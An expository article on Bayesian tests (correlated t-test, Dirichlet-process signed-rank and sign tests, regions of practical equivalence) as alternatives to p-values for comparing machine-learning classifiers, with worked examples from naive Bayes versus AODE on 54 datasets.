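# Bayesian alternatives to significance testing for comparing machine-learning experiments, and what they cost to run

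## What a p-value and a posterior each say about two learning methods

Researchers in machine learning compare two methods by running both on the same data and scoring the results. The scores nearly always differ, and part of any difference is due to chance, so researchers use statistical analysis to judge whether the methods themselves differ. The usual analysis is null-hypothesis significance testing (NHST). The analyst assumes that the methods do not differ, calculates the probability of data at least as extreme as those observed (the p-value), and rejects the assumption if that probability is low. Bayesian analysis starts instead with a probability distribution over the size of the difference and updates it with the data. The analyst can use the updated distribution (the posterior) to calculate the probability that one method is better, or that the two are equivalent for practical purposes.

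### One experiment and its sources of luck

A standard example in this literature compares two simple classifiers, programs that assign examples to classes. Naive Bayes treats the features of an example as independent of one another within each class. AODE (averaged one-dependence estimators) relaxes that assumption by averaging over several models, in each of which the features may also depend on one chosen feature. In *Time for a Change*, Benavoli, Corani and colleagues (2017) ran both classifiers on 54 public datasets and measured accuracy by ten-fold cross-validation, which splits a dataset into ten parts, or folds, and tests each classifier on every fold after training it on the other nine. They did this ten times with new random splits, which gave 100 pairs of accuracies for each dataset. Since both classifiers train and test on the same folds, each pair reduces to a single difference,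 and the result for one dataset is a list of differences $x_1, \dots, x_{100}$ with mean $\bar{x}$.

Suppose that the mean favours AODE by one percentage point. We can conclude little from this figure alone, because another run of the experiment would have produced a different one. Dietterich (1998), in *Approximate Statistical Tests for Comparing Supervised Classification Learning Algorithms*, traced this variation to four sources. The test examples are a random draw, and a small draw can favour one classifier even if the two would do equally well on the whole population. The training examples are also a random draw, and for some algorithms, such as decision trees, adding or deleting a few examples can change the resulting classifier a great deal. Many algorithms also use randomness themselves. For example, a neural network's starting weights depend on a random seed. Finally, some test labels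 may be wrong. A researcher who wants to recommend a method in general faces a fifth source, the choice of datasets, since a method that does better on ten datasets may do worse on the eleventh.

Within one run of cross-validation, any two training sets share eight of their nine folds, so the 100 differences are not independent. An analysis that treats them as independent will understate the uncertainty.

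### The significance test

The null hypothesis is the assumption that the test sets out to reject. In Dietterich's version, two learning algorithms that train on a random training set of fixed size have the same error rate on a random test example. The analyst boils the data down to one number, the test statistic $T$, and computes the p-value:

$$p = P(T \ge t_{\text{observed}} \mid H_0),$$

the probability, if the null hypothesis $H_0$ were true, of a result at least as extreme as the one observed.

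A small case from Salzberg (1997), in *On Comparing Classifiers*, shows the arithmetic. Two algorithms work through the same test examples and disagree in correctness on 50 of them; algorithm A is right in 35 of these and B in 15. If the two were equally good, each disagreement would be the toss of a fair coin, and the chance of 35 or more wins for A would be

$$\sum_{s=35}^{50} \binom{50}{s}\, 0.5^{50} \approx 0.003.$$

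Doubling this figure to include an equally lopsided result in favour of B gives a two-sided p-value of about 0.006. With 30 wins instead of 35, the one-sided probability would be about 0.10.

By convention, the analyst rejects the null hypothesis when $p$ falls below a threshold $\alpha$, usually 0.05. A Type I error, or false alarm, is rejecting a null hypothesis that is true. If the test's assumptions hold, the long-run rate of false alarms is at most $\alpha$. A Type II error is failing to reject a null hypothesis that is false. The power of a test is the probability that it rejects the null hypothesis when a difference exists.

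Machine-learning researchers began using these tests seriously in the late 1990s, and the early papers mostly warned against misusing them. Salzberg described a study that had compared fourteen variants of classification algorithms with a default classifier on eleven datasets, and had called a difference significant whenever a t-test gave $p < 0.05$. With 154 tests, 7.7 "significant" results would be expected even if no variant differed from the default. Dietterich then measured the false-alarm rates of five tests by experiment and advised researchers never to use two of them, including the t-test on repeated random splits of the data. For algorithms that can run only once, Dietterich recommended McNemar's test, which is closely related to the coin-tossing calculation above. For those that can run ten times, Dietterich recommended a new test based on five rounds of two-fold cross-validation.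 Demšar (2006), in *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets*, addressed studies with many datasets, for which a survey of five years of papers from the International Conference on Machine Learning had found no established procedure. Demšar recommended the Wilcoxon signed-ranks test for comparing two classifiers, which ranks the datasets by the size of the difference, and the related Friedman test for comparing more than two.

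Eleven years later, in *Time for a Change*, Demšar and three co-authors asked the field to abandon NHST altogether. Practice had hardly moved in that direction. In *Not All Claims are Created Equal*, Sadeqi Azer, Khashabi and colleagues (2019) reviewed the 439 papers from the 2018 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics and found p-values in 73, confidence intervals in 6 and Bayesian methods in none. According to *Using p-values for the comparison of classifiers* (2022), comparisons of classifiers were still frequently based on NHST.

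### The posterior and its three areas

Let $\theta$ be the true mean difference in accuracy, naive Bayes minus AODE. A Bayesian analyst first writes down a prior $p(\theta)$, the probability distribution given to $\theta$ before seeing the data, and a likelihood $p(\text{data} \mid \theta)$, the probability of the observed data for each candidate value of $\theta$. Bayes' rule combines them into the posterior:

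$$p(\theta \mid \text{data}) = \frac{p(\text{data} \mid \theta)\, p(\theta)}{p(\text{data})}.$$

The posterior is a curve over all possible differences, and areas under it are probabilities. A range that holds 95% of the area is a 95% credible interval, so $\theta$ lies inside it with probability 0.95, given the model and the prior. The area to the left of zero is the probability that AODE is the more accurate classifier.

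However, a gain in accuracy often has little practical value. *Bayesian comparison of learning algorithms for dummies*, the documentation for the baycomp package, which runs these tests, gives the example of two classifiers with accuracies of 85.14% and 85.13%. Hardly anybody would choose between them based on that difference. The analyst therefore defines a region of practical equivalence (ROPE), a range of differences too small to matter. Benavoli and colleagues use plus or minus one percentage point for classifiers, and say that other domains may need a different value.

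The edges of the ROPE, −0.01 and 0.01, divide the posterior into three areas. On a squash-storage dataset, the area below −0.01 gives a probability of 0.788 that AODE is better by more than one percentage point. The area between the edges gives a probability of 0.086 that the two classifiers are practically equivalent. The remaining area gives a probability of 0.126 that naive Bayes is better by more than one percentage point. An analyst who requires 95% probability would not declare a winner. Someone who has to choose a classifier now can still use these probabilities to pick AODE and estimate the risk.

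### The charges against the p-value, and the replies

The most basic complaint of Benavoli and colleagues is that researchers want the probability of a hypothesis given the data, $p(H_0 \mid \text{data})$, while the p-value is a probability of data given the hypothesis. They quote a published paper that treats a 90% confidence level as a 90% probability that the new method is better. The two quantities can differ greatly. If 90 of 100 proposed improvements make no difference and 10 work, a test with $\alpha = 0.05$ and a power of 0.5 will, on average, give significant results for 4.5 of the useless proposals and 5 of the useful ones. Nearly half of the significant results are then false positives, although each has a p-value below 0.05.

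This criticism of the method is only partly fair, because no textbook defines the p-value as the probability of a hypothesis, and a researcher who reads it that way is misusing it. But the misuse is common. Of 55 language-technology researchers surveyed by Sadeqi Azer and colleagues, 86% said they were fairly to completely confident in interpreting p-values, and only a small share of them correctly answered a basic question about the interpretation. Even when used correctly, a p-value does not give the probability of the hypothesis. Getting from $p(\text{data} \mid H_0)$ to $p(H_0 \mid \text{data})$ requires a prior (in the example above, the 90 useless proposals in every 100), and frequentist statistics, the school to which NHST belongs, does not use one.

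Benavoli and colleagues argue that no two distinct classifiers have exactly the same accuracy, so the researcher learns nothing new from rejecting exact equality. This objection applies to the method itself, at least in its usual form with a null value of exactly zero. Defenders can answer that a rejection normally comes with a sign, and the direction of a difference is worth knowing even when its existence is no surprise. They can also replace the point null with a margin and test whether the difference is larger than one percentage point, or whether it is smaller. Such equivalence tests exist and need no prior.

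If the null hypothesis is never quite true, enough data will always reject it, however trivial the difference, because the p-value depends on both the size of the effect and the amount of data. Benavoli and colleagues illustrate this with the hepatitis dataset. A t-test on 15 of the 100 differences was not significant ($p = 0.077$), but on all 100 it was ($p = 0.048$). Yet nearly all the differences lay within one percentage point of zero, and almost all of the posterior's mass was inside the ROPE, so the Bayesian analysis of the same data found the two methods equivalent.

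The example is better evidence against the 0.05 threshold than against the p-value. The evidence barely changed between p = 0.077 and p = 0.048, but the threshold turns that small change into opposite verdicts. The example is also a rather weak illustration of the claim that more data can make anything significant, because the additional 85 differences came from further rounds of cross-validation on the same examples. The t-test corrects for overlapping training sets, so the standard error of the mean difference is about 0.42 standard deviations with 15 differences and 0.35 with 100, and it can never fall below one third of a standard deviation, however many rounds are run. Making a truly trivial difference significant would require a larger dataset.

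Frequentists usually answer this charge by reporting an estimate with a confidence interval, which separates size from precision. A 95% confidence interval contains the values of the difference that a test at the 0.05 level would not reject. Sadeqi Azer and colleagues compared two question-answering systems on 2,376 school science questions. The system built on the language model BERT got 72.4% right, and the other got 68.9%. The one-sided p-value was 0.0037. With a uniform prior on each system's accuracy, the posterior probability that the BERT system is better was 0.996, which is one minus the p-value, and the 95% credible interval ran from 0.9 to 6.1 percentage points. Their reported confidence interval is narrower, at 1.4 to 5.7 points, but its limits match those of a 90% interval. The conventional 95% confidence interval is also about 0.9 to 6.1 points, so a reader learns as much about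 the size of the gap from it as from the posterior.

A large p-value does not show that two methods are equal, because a test can also fail to reject the null hypothesis when there are too few data. Benavoli and colleagues cite a paper that found no significant difference between methods and called this "quite a remarkable conclusion". They also report nearly identical p-values for the audiology and breast-cancer datasets, 0.622 and 0.598, although the differences were clustered around zero in the first and spread much more widely in the second. The fault here lies mostly with the user. Careful frequentists accept that NHST in its usual form cannot confirm equality, so they check whether the confidence interval fits inside the margin of equivalence, or calculate before the experiment how much data they need for adequate power. The Bayesian test does not make up for too little data either.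 On both datasets the posterior straddled the edges of the ROPE, and Benavoli and colleagues could not say whether the classifiers were equivalent or different. However, the areas of the posterior below, within and above the ROPE do show how far the data are from settling the question.

A p-value depends on the experimenter's plan as well as on the results. Say a new method wins on five datasets and loses on the sixth. If the plan was to run six datasets, the one-sided p-value is the chance of five or six wins in six fair tosses, $7/64 \approx 0.11$. If the plan was to stop at the first loss, it is the chance that the first five tosses are all wins, $1/32 \approx 0.03$. The data are the same, but the result is significant only under the second plan. A Bayesian gets the same posterior under both plans, because the likelihood is proportional to $q^5(1-q)$ either way, where $q$ is the method's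 chance of winning on a dataset. A frequentist can answer that a guaranteed error rate has to refer to a procedure, including its stopping rule, and that researchers should fix the procedure in advance. That position is coherent, but few machine-learning researchers work this way, and they tend to use whatever datasets are available. *Bayesian Hypothesis Testing in Machine Learning* (Corani, Benavoli and colleagues, 2015) observes that nobody adjusts the test for this.

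The guaranteed error rate is still the strongest argument for frequentist tests. A valid test at $\alpha = 0.05$ raises a false alarm in at most 5% of the cases in which the null hypothesis is true, whatever anyone believed beforehand, whereas a posterior probability of 0.95 is only as good as the prior and the model behind it. The choice of 0.05 is arbitrary, as the critics say, but a Bayesian who wants a yes or a no also has to choose a threshold. In simulations by Corani and colleagues, the frequentist and Bayesian signed-rank tests led to the same decisions only if a Type I error was treated as 19 times as bad as a Type II error, which means declaring a winner only when the probability of being right exceeds $19/20 = 0.95$. A Bayesian can change the threshold if the errors are weighted differently, but a frequentist who keeps to 0.05 cannot. Corani and colleagues also concede that their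 Bayesian procedure for comparing many classifiers at once makes more Type I errors, and fewer Type II errors, than procedures that cap the chance of even one false alarm across the whole set of comparisons. That trade-off suits someone who screens dozens of candidates and can tolerate a few false positives, but it would not have suited Salzberg, who was worried about 154 tests and a literature full of chance results.

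For their Bayesian t-test, Benavoli and colleagues choose a prior that makes the posterior exactly the bell-shaped curve used in the frequentist test. The one-sided p-value then equals the posterior probability that the difference is in the opposite direction. The Bayesian test uses no additional information about the two classifiers, but it lets the analyst call an area under the curve the probability of a hypothesis. In return, the analyst has to defend a prior.

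A conjugate prior, one that fits the form of the likelihood, gives a posterior with a known formula, so computing it takes almost no time. Richer models, such as those that analyze many datasets together, usually have no such formula, so the analyst has to approximate the posterior by drawing thousands of samples from it with Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC).

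## Naive Bayes against AODE: two tests that need no Markov chain

*Time for a Change*, the tutorial by Benavoli and colleagues, presents two Bayesian tests that need no Markov chain. The Bayesian correlated t-test compares two classifiers on a single dataset, and its posterior has a known formula. The Bayesian signed-rank test compares them across many datasets. Its posterior has no simple formula, but a computer can draw independent samples from it directly. The tutorial illustrates both tests with the comparison of naive Bayes and AODE on 54 datasets described above.

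### Why the hundred differences are correlated

An ordinary t-test divides the mean difference by its standard error, which for $n$ independent differences is the sample standard deviation $\hat\sigma$ divided by $\sqrt{n}$. Cross-validation breaks the independence. Each training set contains nine tenths of the dataset, so if the dataset happens to include some examples that mislead naive Bayes more than AODE, they will be in nearly every training set and will lower nearly every difference. We can write this as

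$$x_i = \mu + c + e_i,$$

where $\mu$ is the true mean difference, $c$ is a shift that all the differences on this dataset share, and $e_i$ is noise that belongs to one fold. If each difference has variance $\sigma^2$ and any two have correlation $\rho$, then $c$ has variance $\rho\sigma^2$ and $e_i$ has variance $(1-\rho)\sigma^2$.

Averaging over more folds shrinks the contribution of $e_i$ but leaves $c$ untouched, so the variance of the mean is $\sigma^2(\rho + (1-\rho)/n)$. The sample variance $\hat\sigma^2$ reflects only the spread around the common shift, and it estimates $(1-\rho)\sigma^2$. Putting the two together gives the corrected standard error:

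$$SE = \hat\sigma\sqrt{\frac{1}{n} + \frac{\rho}{1-\rho}}.$$

The analyst now needs a value for $\rho$, but the differences contain no information about it, because one dataset supplies only one value of $c$ and the mean estimates only the sum $\mu + c$. Corani and Benavoli (2015), in *A Bayesian approach for comparing cross-validated algorithms on multiple data sets*, proved that the maximum-likelihood estimate of $\rho$ is zero for any data. A prior on $\rho$ would not help, because with flat priors on the other parameters, the posterior for $\rho$ would be identical to its prior. The difficulty extends beyond this model. Bengio and Grandvalet (2004), in *No Unbiased Estimator of the Variance of K-Fold Cross-Validation*, proved that no estimator of that variance is unbiased for all distributions.

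Researchers therefore plug in a value. The usual one comes from Nadeau and Bengio (1999), in *Inference for the Generalization Error*, who called it a "naive surrogate":

$$\rho = \frac{n_{te}}{n_{te} + n_{tr}},$$

the size of the test set divided by the size of the whole dataset, or 1/10 for ten-fold cross-validation. To derive it, they assumed that the loss on a test example depends on that example and on the size of the training set, but not on which examples the training set contains. Two random splits then give correlated results only because they share some test examples. This is an odd basis for ten-fold cross-validation, where the folds of one run share no test examples at all, and where the overlap in training examples is exactly what the assumption leaves out. Different runs do test the same examples again, which adds a further correlation that, as Corani and Benavoli note, analysts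 usually ignore.

The case for the heuristic is therefore mainly empirical. Nadeau and Bengio drew 500 samples of 300 examples from a letter-recognition dataset and compared a classification tree with a nearest-neighbour classifier, using tests with a nominal false-alarm rate of 10%. They called the rate for the uncorrected t-test on repeated random splits "ridiculously high", while the rate for the corrected test was never more than slightly above 10%. When they trained on nine tenths of the data, the corrected test was on target or slightly conservative. The corrected test also had more power than Dietterich's test with five rounds of two-fold cross-validation. According to Corani and Benavoli, the heuristic was also effective in later experiments with standard cross-validation.

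### A posterior with a formula

Corani and Benavoli turned the corrected test into a Bayesian one. Their likelihood treats the vector of differences $\mathbf{x}$ as one draw from a multivariate normal distribution in which every difference has mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, and every pair has covariance $\rho\sigma^2$:

$$p(\mathbf{x} \mid \mu, \Sigma) = \frac{\exp\left(-\tfrac12 (\mathbf{x}-\mathbf{1}\mu)^T \Sigma^{-1} (\mathbf{x}-\mathbf{1}\mu)\right)}{(2\pi)^{n/2}\sqrt{|\Sigma|}}, \qquad \Sigma_{ii}=\sigma^2,\quad \Sigma_{ij}=\rho\sigma^2.$$

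With $\rho$ fixed, two unknowns remain, the mean $\mu$ and the precision $\nu = 1/\sigma^2$. The conjugate prior for them is the Normal-Gamma distribution,

$$p(\mu,\nu) = N\!\left(\mu;\, \mu_0, \tfrac{k_0}{\nu}\right) G(\nu;\, a, b),$$

which combines a normal distribution for $\mu$ with a gamma distribution for $\nu$. The posterior is again Normal-Gamma, and its centre for $\mu$ is a weighted average of the observed mean and the prior mean:

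$$\tilde\mu = \frac{m\,\bar{x} + \mu_0/k_0}{m + 1/k_0}, \qquad m = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}.$$

Here $m$ is the number of independent differences that would give as precise an estimate of the mean as the $n$ correlated ones. For $n = 100$ and $\rho = 0.1$, $m$ is about 9.2.

The tutorial sets $\mu_0 = 0$, $k_0 \to \infty$, $a = -1/2$ and $b = 0$. This prior is flat in $\mu$ and in the logarithm of $\sigma$. It is improper, meaning that its total area is infinite, and it spreads over differences larger than 100 percentage points, which cannot occur. The posterior is a proper distribution all the same. Integrating out $\nu$ leaves a Student distribution, a bell curve with slightly heavier tails than the normal:

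$$p(\mu \mid \mathbf{x}) = St\!\left(\mu;\; n-1,\; \bar{x},\; \left(\tfrac{1}{n}+\tfrac{\rho}{1-\rho}\right)\hat\sigma^2\right).$$

It has $n-1$ degrees of freedom, its centre is the observed mean, and its scale is the corrected standard error.

### The anneal dataset, worked through

On the dataset named anneal, the mean difference is −0.0194, so naive Bayes was 1.94 percentage points less accurate than AODE. The standard deviation of the differences is 0.01583. The corrected standard error is

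$$0.01583 \times \sqrt{0.01 + 0.1111} = 0.0055,$$

which gives $t = -0.0194/0.0055 = -3.52$ and a two-sided p-value of 0.00065, or about 0.001. Without the correction, the standard error would have been 0.0016 and $t$ about −12.

The Bayesian test uses the same numbers to define a posterior distribution for $\mu$, which is a Student distribution with 99 degrees of freedom. The edge of the ROPE at −0.01 lies 1.71 standard errors above the centre of this distribution, and 95.4% of the distribution lies below that edge. The posterior probability that naive Bayes is worse by more than one percentage point is therefore 0.954. The probability of practical equivalence is 0.046, and the probability that naive Bayes is better by more than one point is less than one in a million.

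Benavoli and colleagues declare a result when one of the three probabilities exceeds 0.95. They connect the rule to a table of losses in which a wrong declaration has a loss of 20 and making no declaration has a loss of 1. Declaring a result with probability $P$ then has an expected loss of $20(1-P)$, which is below 1 only if $P > 0.95$.

Anneal passes this threshold, but the result depends on the value used for the correlation, since any $\rho$ above about 0.105 would push the probability below 0.95. One passage in the tutorial misprints the heuristic with only the training size in the denominator, which would make $\rho$ equal to 1/9. *Statistical comparison of classifiers through Bayesian hierarchical modelling* (2016) confirms that the correct value for $k$ folds is $1/k$. With the misprinted formula, the probability for anneal would be 0.945 and the test would reach no decision. The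 two-sided p-value would still be about 0.001, because zero is much farther from the observed mean than the edge of the ROPE is.

### What happened in 540 comparisons

The tutorial extends the exercise to five classifiers by adding hidden naive Bayes (HNB, another relaxation of naive Bayes), the decision-tree learner J48, and a grafted version of J48 that adds branches to a finished tree. Comparing all ten pairs of classifiers on 54 datasets gives 540 comparisons. For each one, Benavoli and colleagues ran the frequentist correlated t-test at the 0.05 level and applied the 0.95 rule to the corresponding posterior.

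| Bayesian decision | t-test rejects | t-test does not reject | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practically different | 142 | 0 | 142 |
| Practically equivalent | 6 | 74 | 80 |
| No decision | 51 | 267 | 318 |
| Total | 199 | 341 | 540 |

The Bayesian rule confirmed 142 of the 199 significant differences, or 71%. In six cases it reversed the significance test because the classifiers differed detectably, but by too little to matter. Among the 341 comparisons in which the t-test did not reject the null hypothesis, the Bayesian rule found 74 cases of practical equivalence.

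Benavoli and colleagues point out that the Bayesian test reached more decisions than the t-test, 222 against 199, while claiming fewer differences. This advantage comes entirely from one pair, J48 and its grafted version, which are nearly the same algorithm and account for 40 of the 74 equivalences. In the other nine pairs, the Bayesian test reached 179 decisions and the t-test 195. For distinct classifiers, then, the data were usually too weak to establish equivalence within one percentage point, and the Bayesian test reached no decision in 59% of all 540 comparisons.

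### A frequentist test with the same margin

The comparison in the table replaces a p-value with a posterior, and a null hypothesis of exactly zero with a range of two percentage points. Only the second change affects the counts, because under the tutorial's prior the posterior is the same Student distribution that the frequentist test uses.

Posterior areas match one-sided p-values at any point on the line, including the edges of the ROPE. If a frequentist tests the null hypothesis that naive Bayes is at most one percentage point worse than AODE, the p-value is the posterior area above −0.01. The test therefore rejects at the 0.05 level exactly when the Bayesian probability of a practical difference exceeds 0.95. On anneal the p-value is 0.046. Applied in both directions to all 540 comparisons, this test would find the same 142 practical differences.

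The standard frequentist test of equivalence, two one-sided tests (TOST), sets up two null hypotheses, that the difference is at or below −0.01 and that it is at or above 0.01. If the analyst can reject both at the 0.05 level, the difference must lie between the margins. With the same Student curve, the two p-values are the posterior areas to the left and to the right of the ROPE:

$$p_1 = P(\mu < -0.01 \mid \mathbf{x}), \qquad p_2 = P(\mu > 0.01 \mid \mathbf{x}).$$

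TOST requires each tail probability to be below 0.05, while the Bayesian rule requires their sum to be below 0.05. Every comparison that the Bayesian rule counts as equivalent therefore also passes TOST. If 3% of the posterior lay in each tail, TOST would establish equivalence, but the Bayesian rule would leave the case open because the probability of equivalence would be 0.94. On the tutorial's data, TOST would find at least the same 80 equivalences as the Bayesian rule.

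The posterior therefore adds a different interpretation of the same numbers, which matters most for the 318 undecided comparisons. A frequentist could report $p_1$ and $p_2$ for these too, but could not justify multiplying them by losses. The Bayesian test can also use real prior information, though the tutorial's flat prior includes none.

### Many datasets: the signed-rank test as a count of pairs

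A researcher who wants to recommend a classifier for general use needs a conclusion that applies beyond the datasets tested. The researcher draws it from the mean differences $z_1, \dots, z_q$, one for each of the $q = 54$ datasets. For naive Bayes minus AODE, these differences range from −16.9 to +4.4 percentage points, and most are small.

Demšar's recommendation for this situation, the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, ranks the differences by absolute size and adds up the ranks of the positive ones. For the four differences −2, −1, 4 and 5, the positive ones have ranks 3 and 4, so the statistic is 7. There is another way to get the same number, which is to count the pairs of differences, including each difference paired with itself, whose sum is not negative. Here there are also seven: (4,4), (5,5), (4,5), (−2,4), (−2,5), (−1,4) and (−1,5). Dividing the count by the number of all pairs gives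 an estimate of

$$P(Z + Z' \ge 0),$$

where $Z$ and $Z'$ are the differences on two datasets drawn at random. Benavoli, Mangili and colleagues (2014), in *A Bayesian Wilcoxon signed-rank test based on the Dirichlet process*, built their test on this probability. The frequentist version has to assume that the differences are distributed symmetrically around their median, because otherwise it cannot work out how the statistic behaves under the null hypothesis. The Bayesian version estimates the whole distribution from the data and needs no symmetry, which is convenient for a set of differences with a tail as lopsided as this one.

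### The Dirichlet process

The unknown is now the distribution of the accuracy difference over the population of datasets, so the prior has to be a distribution over distributions. Suppose we divide the possible differences into bins, each containing an unknown share of the population. A Dirichlet distribution can serve as a prior over these shares. It has one parameter per bin and is conjugate, so we update it by adding the number of observed differences in each bin to that bin's parameter. The Dirichlet process is a prior under which the shares have a Dirichlet distribution for every possible choice of bins. Its parameters are a strength $s$ and a base distribution $G_0$, and it gives a bin $B$ the prior parameter $s\,G_0(B)$.

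The tutorial concentrates $G_0$ on a single point $z_0$, which acts as an invented extra dataset, a pseudo-observation. As the bins become narrower, the bin that contains $z_0$ keeps the parameter $s$, each observed difference contributes a parameter of 1, and all other bins have zero. Each draw from the posterior is therefore a set of weights on the observed differences and the pseudo-observation:

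$$P = w_0\,\delta_{z_0} + \sum_{j=1}^{q} w_j\,\delta_{z_j}, \qquad (w_0, w_1, \dots, w_q) \sim Dir(s, 1, \dots, 1),$$

where $\delta_z$ stands for a unit of probability placed at $z$. One draw may give anneal three times the weight of iris, and the next draw may do the reverse. The variation between draws expresses how little 54 datasets reveal about the population. One drawback is that no draw can include a difference that the analyst has not observed or invented, however plausible it may be. This matters more with five datasets than with 54.

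The simpler of the two tests built on this posterior is the Bayesian sign test. It adds up the weights of the datasets whose differences lie below, inside and above the ROPE, which runs from $-r$ to $r$. The three totals $\theta_l$, $\theta_e$ and $\theta_r$ follow a Dirichlet distribution whose parameters are the numbers of datasets in the three regions, with $s$ added to the region that contains $z_0$. The signed-rank test adds up pairs instead:

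$$\theta_l = \sum_{(i,j)\,:\; z_i + z_j < -2r} w_i w_j.$$

The sum runs over all ordered pairs whose two differences average less than $-r$. The pseudo-observation takes part, and each point is also paired with itself. The formulas for $\theta_e$ and $\theta_r$ have the conditions $-2r \le z_i + z_j \le 2r$ and $z_i + z_j > 2r$. These totals have no simple distribution, but sampling them is easy:

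1. Draw $w_0$ from a gamma distribution with shape $s$ and scale 1, draw $w_1, \dots, w_q$ from an exponential distribution with mean 1, and divide all of them by their sum.
2. For every pair $(i, j)$, add $w_i w_j$ to $\theta_l$, $\theta_e$ or $\theta_r$, according to the sum $z_i + z_j$.
3. Record which of the three totals is the largest.
4. Repeat many times, and report how often each total came out largest.

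The draws are independent, so there is no convergence to check. Benavoli and colleagues used 150,000 draws per comparison, which took less than a second on a standard computer.

### What the probabilities refer to

For naive Bayes against AODE, with a ROPE of one percentage point, the signed-rank test gives AODE a probability of 0.897 and practical equivalence a probability of 0.103. Here $\theta_l$ is the chance that the average of the differences on two randomly chosen datasets favours AODE by more than one percentage point, and $\theta_e$ and $\theta_r$ are the corresponding chances for practical equivalence and naive Bayes. The 0.897 is the posterior probability that $\theta_l$ is the largest of the three, not the chance that AODE will do better on the next dataset.

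The inner probability is far lower. If we give the 54 datasets equal weight and count the pairs, 58% of the averages favour AODE by more than a point, 39% lie inside the ROPE and 3% favour naive Bayes. The test is fairly confident that a practical win for AODE is the most common of the three outcomes for a pair of datasets, but that outcome accounts for only somewhat more than half of the pairs. The tutorial misleadingly describes a winning hypothesis as more probable than the other two together. The formula beside that description requires only that it be more probable than each of the others, and the published probabilities fit this weaker condition because they add up to one.

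The signed-rank test's use of pairs also affects the result. On single datasets, AODE is better by more than a point on 24 of the 54, the two are within a point on 27, and naive Bayes is better by more than a point on three. With $s = 0.5$ and the pseudo-observation inside the ROPE, the sign test's posterior is a Dirichlet distribution with parameters 24, 27.5 and 3, which gives a probability of about 0.69 that practical equivalence is the most common outcome. The sign test therefore favours equivalence, while the signed-rank test favours AODE on the same 54 numbers. They differ because naive Bayes has some large losses, and a ten-point loss averaged with a tie is still a five-point loss. The sign test suits a user with one new dataset. Someone who also cares about the size of the losses has reason to prefer the signed-rank test, which is the one the tutorial reports.

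### The ten pairs, and half an invented dataset

The table gives the results of Benavoli and colleagues for all ten pairs, with the two-sided p-values of the frequentist signed-rank test beside them.

| First classifier | Second classifier | p-value | First better | Equivalent | Second better |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | AODE | <0.001 | 0.000 | 0.103 | 0.897 |
| Naive Bayes | HNB | 0.001 | 0.000 | 0.001 | 0.999 |
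| Naive Bayes | J48 | 0.463 | 0.228 | 0.004 | 0.768 |
| Naive Bayes | J48 grafted | 0.394 | 0.182 | 0.002 | 0.815 |
| AODE | HNB | 0.654 | 0.001 | 0.956 | 0.042 |
| AODE | J48 | 0.077 | 0.911 | 0.026 | 0.063 |
| AODE | J48 grafted | 0.106 | 0.892 | 0.035 | 0.073 |
| HNB | J48 | 0.067 | 0.966 | 0.015 | 0.019 |
| HNB | J48 grafted | 0.084 | 0.955 | 0.020 | 0.025 |
| J48 | J48 grafted | <0.001 | 0.000 | 1.000 | 0.000 |

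The last row best shows why a ROPE is useful. Grafting changes the accuracy of J48 consistently enough to produce a tiny p-value, but the change is so small that every posterior draw gives equivalence the highest probability. In the top row, the p-value is about one in a million, but the probability with a ROPE is 0.897, below the 0.95 threshold. Without a ROPE, all 150,000 draws favoured AODE.

HNB clears the threshold against both versions of J48, although neither p-value is below 0.05. This happens because the two-sided test splits its 5% between two directions, while the Bayesian rule puts the whole 5% in one. The ROPE does not explain the wins, since it only makes a win harder to declare. The one-sided p-values would be about 0.034 and 0.042, so a frequentist using them would also have found both differences significant.

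All these figures assume $s = 0.5$ and $z_0 = 0$, which amounts to adding half an invented dataset on which the classifiers tie. To test the effect of this prior, Benavoli and colleagues moved the pseudo-observation to the two extremes, an infinitely large win for one classifier and then for the other. Most probabilities changed by a percentage point or two. The largest shift was for naive Bayes against J48, where the probability for J48 ranged from 0.734 to 0.795. They call the effect minor, but it can change whether a result clears the 0.95 threshold. The probability for HNB against grafted J48 was 0.955 with the original prior, 0.961 when the invented dataset favoured HNB, and 0.944 when it favoured grafted J48.

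The prior matters less as the number of datasets grows. A prior worth half a dataset makes up 0.9% of the total weight with 54 real datasets and 4.8% with ten, and papers commonly use ten or fewer. In 2014, Benavoli and colleagues proposed a stricter procedure that runs the test with both extreme priors and declares a winner only if the two results agree. For 20 differences simulated from a standard normal distribution, the probability that one classifier was better was 0.76 under one extreme prior and 0.87 under the other. When the two results disagreed, the ordinary Wilcoxon test did little better than random guessing. *Imprecise Dirichlet Process* (2014) applies the same idea to unpaired samples and reports the same weakness in the corresponding frequentist test.

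### Running the tests

Researchers can run these tests with a line or two of code. Weka, the software that produced the tutorial's accuracies, includes the frequentist corrected t-test as *Class PairedCorrectedTTester*, and the Python package *baycomp* has the Bayesian tests. The call `two_on_multiple(nbc, j48, rope=1)` takes two lists of average accuracies in per cent, runs the signed-rank test and returns the three probabilities, which are 0.231, 0.007 and 0.762 in the documentation's example. The sign test gives 0.265, 0.133 and 0.602. The user has to supply the ROPE, since without it the function returns only the probabilities that each classifier is better.

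The R function *bSignedRankTest*, which runs the signed-rank test, has a default ROPE of ±0.01, which suits accuracies written as fractions. For accuracies in per cent, that is a hundredth of a percentage point, so almost nothing would count as equivalent. The function also makes only 1,000 draws by default. At a probability of 0.955, this leaves a sampling error of about 0.007, so roughly one run in five would put the probability for HNB against grafted J48 below 0.95 by chance. Draws take little computing time, so it makes sense to use many more. With 150,000, the error falls to about 0.0005.

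### What the signed-rank test leaves out

The signed-rank test reduces the hundred differences on each dataset to their mean, which discards information that more draws cannot restore. On squash-unstored, naive Bayes trails AODE by 5.6 points, but the correlated t-test gives a p-value of 0.304, which implies a standard error of about 5.4 points. On anneal, it trails by 1.9 points, with a standard error of about half a point. The signed-rank test ranks the squash-unstored difference well above the anneal difference, although the evidence for a real difference is much stronger on anneal.

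Corani and Benavoli had tried to keep this information. For each dataset, their Poisson test uses the posterior probability that the second classifier is better as the bias of a coin. It tosses all the coins 100,000 times to estimate the probability that the second classifier wins on more than half of the datasets. In simulations with 50 datasets, the test was generally more powerful than the signed-rank test after ten runs of cross-validation, but less powerful after a single run, when the results on each dataset are noisier. They also split the 54 real datasets into halves and compared the same five classifiers. The Poisson test found the same seven significant differences in each half and in the full collection, while the signed-rank test found three in each half and six in the full collection.

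However, the Poisson test's conclusion holds only for the datasets at hand, because its model does not describe the population they came from. The signed-rank test generalises to a population but, unlike the Poisson test, ignores the uncertainty in each difference. A hierarchical model can generalise and account for that uncertainty, but it has no posterior formula and no direct way to draw independent samples, so the analyst has to run a Markov chain.

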